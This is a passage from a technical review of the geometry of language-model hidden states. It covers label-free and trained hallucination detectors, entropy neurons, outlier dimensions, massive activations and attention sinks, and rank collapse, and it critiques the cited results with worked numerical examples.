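In *D-Score*, Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026) remove the effect of size by counting the singular values that are at least a fixed fraction of the largest. They expect a higher count for hallucinations, meaning texts with false or unsupported claims. They argue that a coherent text keeps its hidden states concentrated in a few directions. If the text makes a claim that conflicts with information available to the model, the hidden states may also carry traces of that counter-evidence, which add directions.

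They prove that the D-Score rises by at least q if such traces occupy q directions perpendicular to the rest, each strong enough to count but no stronger than the leading direction. This follows almost directly from the definition of the D-Score. Whether doubt takes this form inside a model has to be tested empirically.

The empirical results are modest. Raimondi and colleagues passed existing texts through three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On FAVA, a set of model outputs with annotated factual errors, the D-Score's AUROC was 0.63 to 0.67, against 0.57 to 0.58 for the hidden score. On summaries from RAGTruth, where the errors are claims that the source does not support, it was 0.57 to 0.62 against 0.52 to 0.55. These figures use the best layer for each model, which makes them optimistic. With the threshold set so that about 5% of sound FAVA texts raised a false alarm, the D-Score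 caught only 13% to 18% of the hallucinated ones. (They also list identical AUROCs for Llama-2 and Llama-3 on all three scores based on output probabilities. That looks like a copying error, so I would rely only on the comparison with the hidden score.)

One of their checks helps separate confidence from correctness. They asked each model whether each FAVA text contained a hallucination, then dropped the hallucinated texts that the model had failed to flag. AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.73 for Llama-3, but only from 0.64 to 0.65 for Vicuna, and it did not rise for Llama-2. The Llama-3 result is consistent with the score tracking the model's confidence rather than correctness, but it is based on 118 texts, and the results for the other two models provide little support for this interpretation.

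The hidden score did much better on mathematics. Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning*, had Qwen2.5 models attempt 86 problems three times each. At a layer fixed in advance, the hidden score computed from the whole response had an AUROC of 0.81 for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 0.83 for the 7-billion one. Computed from only the first fifth of the response, it had 0.81 and 0.89. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the response's words were under the model, reached only 0.55 on the larger model's full responses. The hidden score's performance is the best label-free result in this group of studies, and it suggests that hidden states can contain information about errors that word probabilities do not capture.

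### Movement during reasoning

Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, measure how hidden states change both from token to token and from layer to layer. For each new token, they compute how far the hidden state at each layer has moved since the previous token. They average these distances over layers, giving most weight to the layers that changed the current token's hidden state most, and then average the result over the response. The resulting score, which they call StALT, needs no training.

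In reasoning models, which write out long solutions before answering, correct responses tended to have higher StALT. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, StALT predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.82 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 0.74 on MATH-500, a harder set. The number of tokens in the response predicted correctness about as well, with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.73. However, StALT still distinguished correct from incorrect responses of similar length in the one case Furuya and Tanimura checked. In two models that were not built for long reasoning, StALT's AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.59 on these datasets and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

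Their experiments on Qwen3-4B suggest that StALT tracks how much the model has to work out rather than whether its answer is right. Switching on the model's thinking mode raised both StALT and accuracy. But when the prompt included part or all of a worked solution, accuracy rose while StALT fell in both correct and incorrect responses. Fine-tuning the model on solutions to the same problems also raised accuracy slightly while StALT steadily fell. Under fixed conditions, higher StALT can still go with correct answers, but a fall in StALT does not mean that a model has become less accurate.

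### Classifiers trained on geometric features

The highest AUROCs come from methods that train on labelled answers. Masoomi and colleagues reduce each hidden state to 15 coordinates and describe a response by seven features of its path: mean position, spread around that mean, first position, last position, mean velocity, mean speed and variation in speed. They train a logistic regression, a linear classifier, on these features to predict whether the response is correct. On unseen questions, its AUROCs were 0.88, 0.85 and 0.90 for models of 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. With only the first 64 tokens, they were 0.88, 0.80 and 0.84.

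Despite the paper's title, much of what the classifier uses is position rather than shape. The path's mean, first and last positions would all change if the whole path moved without bending or stretching. A classifier trained on positions is close to an ordinary linear probe. Its success shows that the hidden states contain information about correctness, but not that the information lies in their geometry.

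EigenTrack, which Ettori (2026) presents in *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning*, measures shape more directly. It computes 22 features at each step, most of them from the singular values of recent hidden states, including their entropy and the gaps between them. A small recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step, then learns from labelled examples to recognise hallucinations. The best version had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.94 across seven models, and most of the improvement came within the first 16 generated tokens.

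These figures are hard to interpret because the classifier could have done well just by detecting whether the question fit the passage. Ettori obtained factual answers by pairing a passage with its proper question, and hallucinated ones by pairing it with an unrelated question. Another language model checked the answers.

Ettori also describes hallucinated sequences as concentrating variance in a few directions and as having flatter, more dispersed spectra. Both can be true if these sequences have more total variance, because Ettori measures concentration as the sum of the five largest eigenvalues without dividing by the total. The signal would then partly reflect the total variance rather than the shape of the spectrum.

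The table summarises what each method needs. The AUROCs come from different models and datasets, so they do not rank the methods.

| Method | Training labels? | Also needs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimension | No | Hidden states of other answers | 0.71–0.79 on four question sets |
| LLM-Check hidden score | No | A choice of layer | 0.81–0.83 on full maths responses; 0.52–0.58 on FAVA and RAGTruth |
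| D-Score | No | A choice of layer and cut-off for counting | 0.57–0.67 on FAVA and RAGTruth |
| StALT | No | Hidden states from every layer | 0.60–0.84 in Qwen3; 0.50–0.59 in non-reasoning models |
| Masoomi and colleagues' classifier | Yes | A choice of layer | 0.85–0.90 on full maths responses |
| EigenTrack | Yes | Hidden states from several layers | 0.82–0.94 on its own test set |

Even the label-free scores usually need some labelled answers to set the threshold above which an answer is flagged as unreliable.

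### How much of the signal is difficulty

Masoomi and colleagues used an unusual mixture of 86 mathematics problems, with 43 from the easiest of five levels and 43 from the hardest. The 7-billion-parameter model got 96% of its responses right on the easy problems and 48% on the hard ones. Guessing that answers to easy problems are right and answers to hard ones are wrong would therefore score well. The accuracies they report imply the AUROCs in the second column below.

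| Model | Difficulty label alone | Classifier, full response | Classifier, first 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

For the middle model, the classifier barely improves on the difficulty label, and with 64 tokens it does worse. For the other two models, it adds about 0.10 on full responses. Some of that gain could still come from difficulty, since problems within one level also vary in difficulty.

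The hidden score fares worse in this comparison. Its full-response AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.83 are only 0.03 above what the difficulty label alone would give. The 0.89 from the first fifth of the larger model's responses is a clearer improvement. But the model has written little of its solution by then, so the score may reflect the kind of problem rather than any mistake the model has made.

The shape of a path varies with problem difficulty. After centring each path, Masoomi and colleagues counted how many perpendicular directions were needed to cover 95% of its variance. In the largest model, the average was 155 for easy problems and 285 for hard ones. Counts of this kind predicted the difficulty level with AUROCs of 0.90, 0.94 and 0.96 for the three models, but harder problems also tend to have longer solutions, and length alone can raise the count.

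The cleanest test would compare correct and wrong responses to the same question. This dataset doesn't allow that test, because it has only three responses per question, and for most questions all three are correct or all three are wrong.

### How a longer vector can lower confidence

The evidence so far is almost entirely correlational. For confidence there is also a known mechanism, but it involves the length of a single vector, not the shape of a cloud. To predict the next token, a model normalises the last hidden state (rescales it to a standard size), multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score, and converts the scores to probabilities.

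Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied a small group of units in the last layer's MLP called entropy neurons. Each adds a large vector to the residual stream, but in directions that the unembedding matrix almost ignores. Write the hidden state as x = s + n, where n is the part in those ignored directions and s is the rest, perpendicular to it. The scores are then approximately proportional to

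W s / √(‖s‖² + ‖n‖²)

where W is the unembedding matrix. Increasing n leaves the top of the fraction alone and makes the bottom larger, so every score shrinks by the same factor. For example, if two tokens have scores of 4 and 2, their probabilities are 88% and 12%. If n grows until the whole vector is twice as long, the scores become 2 and 1, and the probabilities 73% and 27%. The model still prefers the same token, but less strongly.

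In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the 768 directions have almost no effect on the scores, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely into these. To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the model's prediction error changed, first normally and then with the normalisation's rescaling factor held fixed. Fixing the factor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons but removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons, which shows that the entropy neurons act largely through the normalisation. Similar neurons exist in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama-2-7B.

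These neurons appear to limit the model's confidence. When a passage of text repeats, GPT-2 becomes very confident about what comes next. Preventing one entropy neuron's activation from rising above its usual level during the repeat cut the entropy of the output probabilities by up to 70%, making the model even more confident. In ordinary text, the same neuron makes correct predictions slightly worse but prevents very large errors when the model is confidently wrong.

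This is good causal evidence, but it does not show that vector length measures confidence in general. If the whole hidden state doubles in length, normalisation cancels the change. Extra length in a direction that favours one token raises confidence, and only extra length in the ignored directions lowers it in this way. The mechanism also cannot explain the hidden score's results on mathematics, because Masoomi and colleagues computed that score about three-quarters of the way through the model, before the last-layer neurons act.

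### A model in which right and wrong paths look alike

If correct reasoning had a characteristic shape, it should also appear in models that reason without words. The COCONUT method trains a model to feed its last hidden state back in as the next input instead of writing out its steps. Wang, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning*, applied it to GPT-2 on GSM8K, with six of these hidden states, or "thoughts", per problem. They switched off random parts of the network to produce different paths, then compared the thoughts and paths that led to right answers with those that led to wrong ones.

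| Measure | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Evenness of spread over directions (1 is perfectly even) | 0.0134 | 0.0130 |
| Sparsity of each vector (higher means fewer active coordinates) | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Directness of the path | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Total turning angle (radians) | 9.32 | 9.38 |
| Spread around the path's mean | 19.81 | 19.39 |

Only the last of the path measures differed significantly (p = 0.023), by about a sixth of a standard deviation. The near-identical directness is also hard to reconcile with the argument in *Beyond Scalars* that confident, valid reasoning moves steadily in one direction.

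Wang and colleagues also used labels to train models to recognise good thoughts, then used these models to choose among 16 attempts at each problem. The best model raised accuracy only from 31.1% to 33.4%, while perfect choices would have raised it to 42.6%. Correctness was therefore hard to read from these vectors even with trained models, not only from their shape.

This result may not generalise far. GPT-2 is a small model, and six points give only a rough description of a path. The vectors also fall into two clusters according to their position within each reasoning step, so every path probably zigzags between them, which could hide subtler differences in shape. Some answers also hardly depend on the thoughts. With five attempts per problem, the model solved 39.2% of problems, and it still solved 12.6% when random noise replaced every thought.

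Wang and colleagues argue that training doesn't push right and wrong thought vectors apart because it rewards correct final text but gives the vectors no direct guidance. If they are right, any geometric difference between right and wrong answers depends on how a model was trained, and a score that works on one model would need to be tested again on another.

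## The case that the shape reflects a few oversized coordinates and one token

Anisotropy, matrix entropy and effective rank can take extreme values even when most of a cloud of hidden states is unremarkable. A text's hidden states form a table with one row per token and one column per coordinate. In many trained models, a few columns hold very large values in nearly every row, and one row, usually the first, has a far larger norm than the others. The large columns are called outlier dimensions, and they can push the average cosine towards 1. The large row comes from massive activations, and it can push matrix entropy towards 0. Both effects can occur regardless of the text's meaning or the model's confidence in it.

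### From a narrow cone to a few coordinates

Ethayarajh's finding that random words in GPT-2's last layer point in almost the same direction suggested that the whole cloud sits in a narrow cone. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the cone to a few coordinates. The cosine of two vectors is a sum with one term per coordinate, aᵢbᵢ / (‖a‖ ‖b‖). They averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens to measure how much each coordinate adds to the average cosine. If the cone were a property of the whole space, each of the 768 coordinates would contribute about 0.13% of the average cosine. The table gives results for the most anisotropic layer of each model and for Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that assign each word one fixed vector of 300 numbers.

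| Model | Average cosine | Share from largest coordinate | Share from top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 97% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 89% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 95% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3% | 8% |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 11% | 30% |

One large coordinate can make vectors point in nearly the same direction even when their other coordinates are unrelated. Suppose 767 coordinates of each vector are +1 or −1 at random and the last is always 100. The average cosine between two such vectors is then 10,000 / 10,767, or 0.93. The imbalance is even greater in XLNet's last layer, where the largest coordinate averages 180, while the others average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

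One to three coordinates account for most of the variation in cosine similarity in some layers of BERT, XLNet and GPT-2. A large but constant coordinate would raise every cosine without much changing which pairs look most similar, so Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top coordinates and measured how well the new cosines predicted the originals. After they removed one coordinate, the new cosines explained only 5% of the variance in the originals in layer 11 of BERT and 3% in XLNet's last layer. In GPT-2's last layer, the new cosines explained 82% of the variance after they removed one coordinate but only 23% after they removed three.

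These coordinates respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input. They also hide information about meaning. When Timkey and van Schijndel rescaled every coordinate to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the models' cosines agreed better with human ratings of word similarity in almost every layer. The late layers, which had seemed to lose word meaning, now did about as well as the middle ones. Comparing layers by raw cosine can therefore make a change in a few coordinates look like a change in what the layers represent.

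*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) found the same problem in some newer models. It compared cosine with 18 other similarity scores in 19 models, using seven datasets of labelled sentence pairs. In nine of the models, a single coordinate held more than 1% of the variance. The best alternative to cosine raised the rank correlation with the labels by an average of 0.055 in those nine, compared with 0.001 in the other ten. GPT-2 was the extreme case, with 41% of its variance in one coordinate and an average cosine of 0.996 between random sentences.

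Parupudi then removed the ten leading directions from each cloud. In the nine affected models, this raised cosine's correlation with the labels from 0.324 to 0.417 and cut the alternatives' advantage over cosine by 87%. Removing ten random directions cut it by only 10%. In the other ten models, removing the leading directions slightly lowered cosine's correlation, so those directions carried useful information and discarding them by default is unsafe.

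### Outlier dimensions and word frequency

Researchers identify outlier dimensions by different criteria, including the size of the model's weights, the variance of the hidden states and their median value. Two studies of "outliers" may therefore be about different coordinates.

*BERT Busters* (2021) found that disabling a few outlier dimensions in the weights, which changes less than 0.0001% of a model's parameters, significantly disrupts six models of the BERT family. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, replicated the effect and looked for a cause. In BERT-base, they disabled two of the 768 coordinates in every layer by setting 48 of the model's 110 million parameters to zero. Accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 84.5% to 58.4%. Disabling two random coordinates made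 no difference.

They found that the size of a token's hidden state in these two coordinates correlates with how often the token occurs in the training data, much more strongly than in random coordinates. For one coordinate, the correlation is highest in the middle layers, where disabling the coordinate also does the most harm. For the other, the correlation is highest in the early layers, but disabling the coordinate harms BERT's word predictions most near the final layers. Frequency thus explains the size of these values better than it explains their importance to the model.

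Models of other kinds of data give mixed support to the frequency explanation. Puccetti and colleagues found no outliers in a protein model or an audio model, and suggest this is because the models have vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens. But an image model did have outliers, although it has no vocabulary of words, and disabling two of its coordinates cut accuracy on a 100-class task from 92.5% to 84.9%.

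In decoder models, the outlier coordinates of the last layer relate to the frequency of the word the model is about to produce. For *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 50,000 passages of 100 words and recorded the predicted next token. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its median size was among the top 1% of all values in the layer, and found between 4 and 36 outliers per model.

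Pythia-12B has 36 outliers among its 5,120 coordinates. Setting them to zero lowered its accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% and raised the number of different tokens it predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. When Macocco and colleagues kept only those 36, the model predicted just 195 different tokens, and "the" in almost a third of cases. Its accuracy was 4.7%, which is possible with so few tokens because "the" and "a" make up 7.5% of the correct answers. The outliers favor common words by default, and the other coordinates can override them. Five of the eight models behaved this way. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, removing the outliers had little effect, and in Stable-12B it greatly reduced performance but made the predictions less varied.

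Puccetti and colleagues had found the opposite in BERT, which predicted common words more often after they removed its outliers. Macocco and colleagues point to differences in the type of model and the definition of an outlier. The interventions also differ. Puccetti and colleagues disabled the coordinates in every layer, which may damage BERT so broadly that it falls back on common words, while Macocco and colleagues changed only the last layer. In both studies, however, the outliers are tied to word frequency, so a measure that they dominate will partly reflect a text's vocabulary.

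### Massive activations and attention sinks

Massive activations are rarer and more extreme than outlier dimensions. According to Macocco and colleagues, a model typically has four or fewer massive activations, which occur only on particular tokens, are most prominent in the middle layers, and can be 1,000 times the average value. The last-layer outliers occur on most inputs, and by one published criterion none of them is a massive activation.

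In many models, massive activations appear abruptly. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces them to layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. Before that layer, the first token's vector is about as long as the others. In layer 7, the normalisation step before the MLP enlarges the first token's vector much more than the rest, and the MLP then amplifies it further, until it is hundreds of times larger. Because later layers only add to the residual stream, the vector stays large through the middle of the model.

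The first token's hidden state also comes to point in nearly the same direction for every input. This is expected in a model that starts every text with the same marker, but it also happens in Qwen3-4B, which has no such marker and whose first token can be any word. After layer 7, that token's hidden state is almost the same whatever the word is.

Attention sinks begin in the next layer. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, even when the text contains nothing useful for that head to collect. In that case, many heads in the middle layers put most of their weight on the first token. The value vectors they collect from it are close to zero, so these heads add almost nothing to the residual stream.

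### How one token lowers the entropy of a whole text

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that a sufficiently long first token must give the within-text cloud a dominant direction. Let M be the first token's squared length and R the summed squared length of all the others. Now measure the cloud along the first token's own direction. The first token contributes all of M. Every other token contributes its squared length times cos² θ, where θ is its angle to the first token. Write the sum of these contributions as αR, where α is between 0 and 1. The leading direction captures at least as much squared length as any other direction, so

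σ₁² ≥ M + αR

The total squared length is M + R, and the leading direction's share is therefore at least

p = (M + αR) / (M + R)

which is never less than M / (M + R). This also limits the entropy. With r directions in all, entropy is highest when the remaining share, 1 − p, spreads evenly over the other r − 1, which gives

H ≤ −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) + (1 − p) log(r − 1)

If the first token in a 100-token text has norm 1,000, and the other 99 have norm 10 and are perpendicular to one another, then M is 1,000,000 and R is 99 × 100 = 9,900. The leading share is therefore at least 1,000,000 / 1,009,900, or 0.990. The entropy is at most 0.100, and the effective rank is at most exp(0.100), or about 1.1. Without the first token, the remaining tokens spread equally over 99 directions, so the effective rank is 99.

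The next table applies several measures to this text, assuming that the first token is perpendicular to the rest.

| Measure | All 100 tokens | First token left out | All 100, each scaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading direction's share | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Effective rank | 1.1 | 99 | 100 |
| RankMe | 19.7 | 99 | 100 |
| Average cosine | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average cosine is 0 throughout because it ignores length, so one long token can explain a low entropy but not a high average cosine. A high average cosine requires something that most of the vectors share, such as an outlier dimension. RankMe falls less than effective rank because it doesn't square the singular values. Centring would hardly help, because the mean of the 100 vectors is mostly one hundredth of the first token's vector, and subtracting it leaves that token with 99% of its length.

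The result also depends on text length. With 999 ordinary tokens instead of 99, the leading share falls to 0.91 and the effective rank rises to about 2.5, though the model processes each token exactly as before.

The same problem can also affect some of the proposed error detectors. In this example, the D-Score would count only one singular value at any cut-off above 1% of the largest, no matter how the other 99 tokens were arranged. The LLM-Check hidden score is less affected because it averages the logarithms of the squared singular values. The first token raises it only from 4.61 to 4.70 here, but would raise it more in a shorter text.

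### Evidence that this causes the compression valley

In real models, the length of the first token's hidden state and the compression valley change together. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran 7,500 school-level maths problems through six models with between 410 million and 8 billion parameters. In the layers where the first token's hidden state became 1,000 to 10,000 times longer, entropy dropped and most attention heads developed sinks. The correlation between layer-to-layer changes in this length and in entropy averaged −0.9. The correlation between length and sinks was weaker, at 0.58. Within each model, the transition happened at the same layer whatever the input, and results were similar on code, web text and harder maths.

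The theorem also predicts the depth of the valley. In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, the measured entropy nearly equals the upper bound. The valley ends when the ordinary tokens grow and the first token's lead over them shrinks from over 1,000 times to less than 10 times. In the worked example, cutting the first token's norm from 1,000 to 100 would lower its share to 0.50 and raise the effective rank from 1.1 to 19.7.

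The strongest evidence is an intervention in LLaMA3 8B, in which Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues deleted only what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token. The first token then stayed within twice the length of the others, instead of growing to about 100 times their length. Entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02. The share of heads with a sink, normally 0.85 to 1.0, was zero.

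How far the entropy recovered is unclear, because the paper labels the plotted entropy "normalized" but quotes it in bits. A value of 0.4 to 0.5 would mean a well-spread cloud if the maximum is 1, but an effective rank of only 1.3 to 1.4 if the unit is bits. The plot labels favour the first interpretation.

The pattern has exceptions. Qwen2 7B and Pythia-410M lengthen the first token's vector over several layers, and the valley disappears only if the intervention covers all of them. In some models, the intervention restores the entropy but the sinks remain, so the link to entropy is stronger than the link to sinks. Gemma 7B reaches the same imbalance by shrinking the other tokens' vectors instead of lengthening the first token's.

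These results undercut the interpretation of the valley as a stage where the model discards noise and keeps useful features. In the worked example, the 99 ordinary tokens keep all their directions and information when the entropy collapses. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues argue that the middle layers produce the best embeddings because a few dominant directions preserve the gist of a text. Their evidence is that simple classifiers do best at 25% to 75% of a model's depth, where the valley is. But Skean and colleagues relied on the same coincidence of depth, and BERT is again a counterexample. A better test would be to remove the massive activation and see whether the embeddings get worse.

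### Giving every token the same length

If differences in token length cause the low values, those values should disappear when all tokens have the same length. Wang tested this in the released Qwen3-0.6B model, without further training.

| Layer | Token lengths | Effective rank | RankMe | Leading direction's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 28 | As produced | 1.06 | 120 | 0.995 |
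| 14 of 28 | Equalised | 309 | 718 | 0.058 |
| Last | As produced | 193 | 771 | 0.134 |
| Last | Equalised | 192 | 765 | 0.131 |

The effective rank of the middle layer rises almost 300-fold, although no vector has changed direction. The cloud contains roughly 120 tokens from each text. If the dominant direction comes from the first token of each text, that token's vector must be about 155 times as long as the others to account for 99.5% of the variance. Ratios in other models are similar.

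The last layer barely changes because Wang recorded it after the model's final normalisation, which had already made the token vectors similar in length. Raw effective rank can therefore appear to recover sharply at the end of a layer-by-layer graph, largely because of where the researcher recorded the vectors.

An effective rank of 1.06 in a healthy model also leaves the measure almost no room to fall if the model deteriorates, which limits its use in monitoring training. Equalising the lengths of the hidden states solves this problem, but it also removes differences in length between ordinary tokens, and some of those differences may be informative. Leaving out the first token keeps them, but only works if the massive activations are confined to that token.

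### Outliers that carry information

One objection to this account is that many models rely on the oversized values, so they are not just a nuisance to subtract. Puccetti and colleagues and Macocco and colleagues showed this when they damaged models by removing the outliers.

Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, tested how well a single outlier coordinate works alone. They fine-tuned eight small models on five tasks that each had two possible answers. Then they discarded every coordinate except the one with the highest variance and chose the answer by whether its value was above or below a threshold. In GPT-2, accuracy on film review sentiment fell only from 91.8% to 91.7%, and average accuracy over the five tasks fell from 81.9% to 79.7%. The average fell much further in BERT, from 83.6% to 69.4%, and in RoBERTa, from 88.2% to 71.2%.

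This seems to conflict with Timkey and van Schijndel, who found that removing GPT-2's dominant coordinates hardly changed its predictions. But they tested word prediction in the original model, while Rudman and colleagues tested the model after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may have put task information into a coordinate that was already large, so the result shows that an outlier can hold such information but not that it did before fine-tuning.

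The evidence suggests that massive activations serve a useful function, but one that is not finely tuned. Shi and colleagues reduced the first token's influence on attention by masking some of its coordinates, which weakened the sinks without eliminating them. The accuracy of a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B rose by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points on five benchmarks. These gains are small, but they show that a model doesn't need its sinks at full strength.

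Even when a coordinate is essential to a model, a geometric measure dominated by it can be a poor summary of the cloud. If one coordinate dominates the average cosine, the cosine mostly reflects what that coordinate encodes, whether that is word frequency, position or the answer to a classification task.

### Anisotropy without outliers

A more serious objection is that anisotropy sometimes occurs without any dominant coordinate. In *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space*, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021) measured the last layer of multilingual BERT in six languages and found no major outliers. The average cosine was 0.24 to 0.27, compared with 0.34 in English BERT. The largest coordinate contributed only 2.5% to 4.1% of that average, compared with 38.5% in English BERT.

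Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*, did find outliers in multilingual BERT. They used a different, case-sensitive version of the model and averaged the token vectors of each sentence. In layer 8, the average cosine was 0.73, and two coordinates supplied 0.39 and 0.16 of that. In the output layer, the average cosine was still 0.61, but no coordinate supplied more than 0.03. The two studies therefore agree that the output layer is anisotropic and that no coordinate dominates it.

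A small shift in many coordinates can also raise the average cosine. If each of 768 coordinates had a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 1, the average cosine would be 0.36 / 1.36, or 0.26, which is about what Rajaee and Pilehvar measured. Every coordinate would contribute equally, so vectors can share a direction without outlier dimensions. Parupudi can still class multilingual BERT as well spread because that study measured how much of the variance one coordinate holds, and a constant shift adds nothing to the variance.

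The shared direction may come from how models learn. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that the vectors of common tokens move less during training than those of rare ones. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the correlation between a token's log frequency and its average distance from its mean position is about −0.5.

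They then assume that the hidden states near any point lie close to a smooth curved surface. A state at a small distance t from that point departs from the tangent plane there by an amount proportional to t², which is much smaller than t. Training updates each weight matrix in proportion to its input, so the updates along the plane are much larger than those perpendicular to it. Later layers then rely more on directions within the plane, which strengthens the next round of updates, and over time a few directions come to dominate.

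To test this, Bernas and colleagues identified the main directions of the hidden states early in the training of ten models. They compared the strength of updates along these directions and along an equal number of perpendicular ones. Early in training, updates along the main directions were often at least ten times as strong. The difference usually persisted later but became small in some models.

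The test supports the theory only weakly. Because each update is proportional to the input, directions in which the inputs vary more should receive larger updates almost automatically. The experiment also measured the anisotropy of the updates rather than of the hidden states. The theory is still a plausible explanation of how a shared direction could grow without an outlier. It doesn't conflict with the explanation of the compression valley, which concerns the length of one token's hidden state.

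### The limits of the mechanism for last-token clouds

The theorem about the first token applies to clouds that include that token. Cheng and colleagues found their peak in intrinsic dimension in clouds made up only of last tokens, so the first token's length cannot directly produce the peak. It can affect the peak indirectly, because sinks change what the last token collects from the rest of the text, but the theorem does not cover that effect.

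Outlier dimensions do occur in last-token vectors. A coordinate with the same value in every vector doesn't affect the distances used to estimate intrinsic dimension, but one that varies widely can dominate them and make the cloud of vectors look almost one-dimensional. Outliers that vary widely would lower the estimate, so they could create a peak in the middle layers only if they had less influence there than in earlier and later layers. Macocco and colleagues found that outliers are more common in the last layer than in earlier ones, which could account for part of the fall after the peak. Rescaling every coordinate to the same variance before estimating the dimension would show how much of the fall they explain.

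## Whether depth makes all tokens alike

A first token with a very long hidden state can bring the rank of a within-text cloud close to 1 while the other tokens stay as varied as before. But a low rank could also mean the tokens really have become alike. Attention gives a reason to expect this, because it averages over tokens, and repeated averaging removes differences. Researchers call the result rank collapse or oversmoothing, a term borrowed from work on graph neural networks.

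### What repeated averaging does

Suppose three tokens have the values 0, 3 and 9 on some coordinate, and attention gives each token a weight of 0.6 on itself and 0.2 on each of the others.

| | Weights on tokens 1, 2, 3 | Start | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.74 |
| Token 2 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 3 | 3.6 | 3.84 | 3.94 |
| Token 3 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 9 | 6.0 | 4.80 | 4.32 |

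Each layer shrinks the differences to 40% of their previous size, and all three values approach the mean, 4. In a decoder, the first token attends only to itself, so the others would move towards its value instead.

In a real model, the differences can shrink even faster because the attention weights depend on the tokens. As the tokens become more alike, so do their attention weights. If every token used exactly the same weights, a single attention step would make them identical.

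Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved how fast this can happen in a stack of attention layers with nothing else in it. Let r be the spread of the tokens, meaning the distance from their matrix to the nearest matrix whose rows are all the same. One layer gives at most c·r³, and L layers give

r_L ≤ c^((3^L − 1)/2) · r₀^(3^L), with c = 4βH / √d

Here H is the number of heads, d is the size of the vectors each head compares, and β is a limit on the size of the weights. The cube arises because the differences that matter in the attention scores are products of two token differences, which makes them of order r². These then multiply differences of order r. If c is 1 and the spread starts at 0.5, it is at most 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 0.00000001 after three. The spread shrinks "doubly exponentially" with depth because the exponent 3^L grows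 exponentially.

The bound guarantees collapse only if √c·r₀ is below 1. With c = 1 and a starting spread r₀ of 2, the bound rises to 8 after one layer, so it doesn't rule anything out. However, Dong and colleagues saw collapse well outside this range in their experiments.

### What the theorem leaves out

A real transformer adds the output of attention to the token's existing vector (a skip connection), so one route through the model bypasses every attention layer and carries the original differences between tokens to the end. Dong and colleagues proved that with skip connections, there are infinitely many settings of the weights for which the spread never shrinks at any depth. This does not prove that training finds such settings. MLPs can slow the collapse by stretching the distances between tokens. They concluded that normalisation makes no difference.

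Dong and colleagues tested this on BERT, ALBERT and XLNet with 32 Wikipedia extracts of 128 tokens each. With skip connections in place, the tokens stayed distinct. Without skip connections, the tokens' spread relative to the size of their vectors fell rapidly towards zero with depth in all three models. Keeping the MLPs did not seem to help, but Dong and colleagues caution that removing the skip connections gave the MLPs inputs very unlike those they were trained on. The experiment shows that skip connections prevent collapse, but not that an intact model is close to collapsing.

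### Collapse as a failure of training

Skip connections may not be enough to keep tokens distinct at the start of training, when the weights are random. Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022) analysed this case in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, assuming that each token attends equally to all the others. Under this assumption, each attention layer adds the same vector to every token. The differences between tokens remain, but the part the tokens share keeps growing and eventually becomes much larger than those differences.

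Noci and colleagues' formulas imply that 100 tokens that start out perpendicular and equally long have an average cosine of about 0.98 after 12 layers. Multiplying each update by 1/√12 lowers that average to about 0.02. Noci and colleagues therefore recommend scaling updates by one over the square root of the depth.

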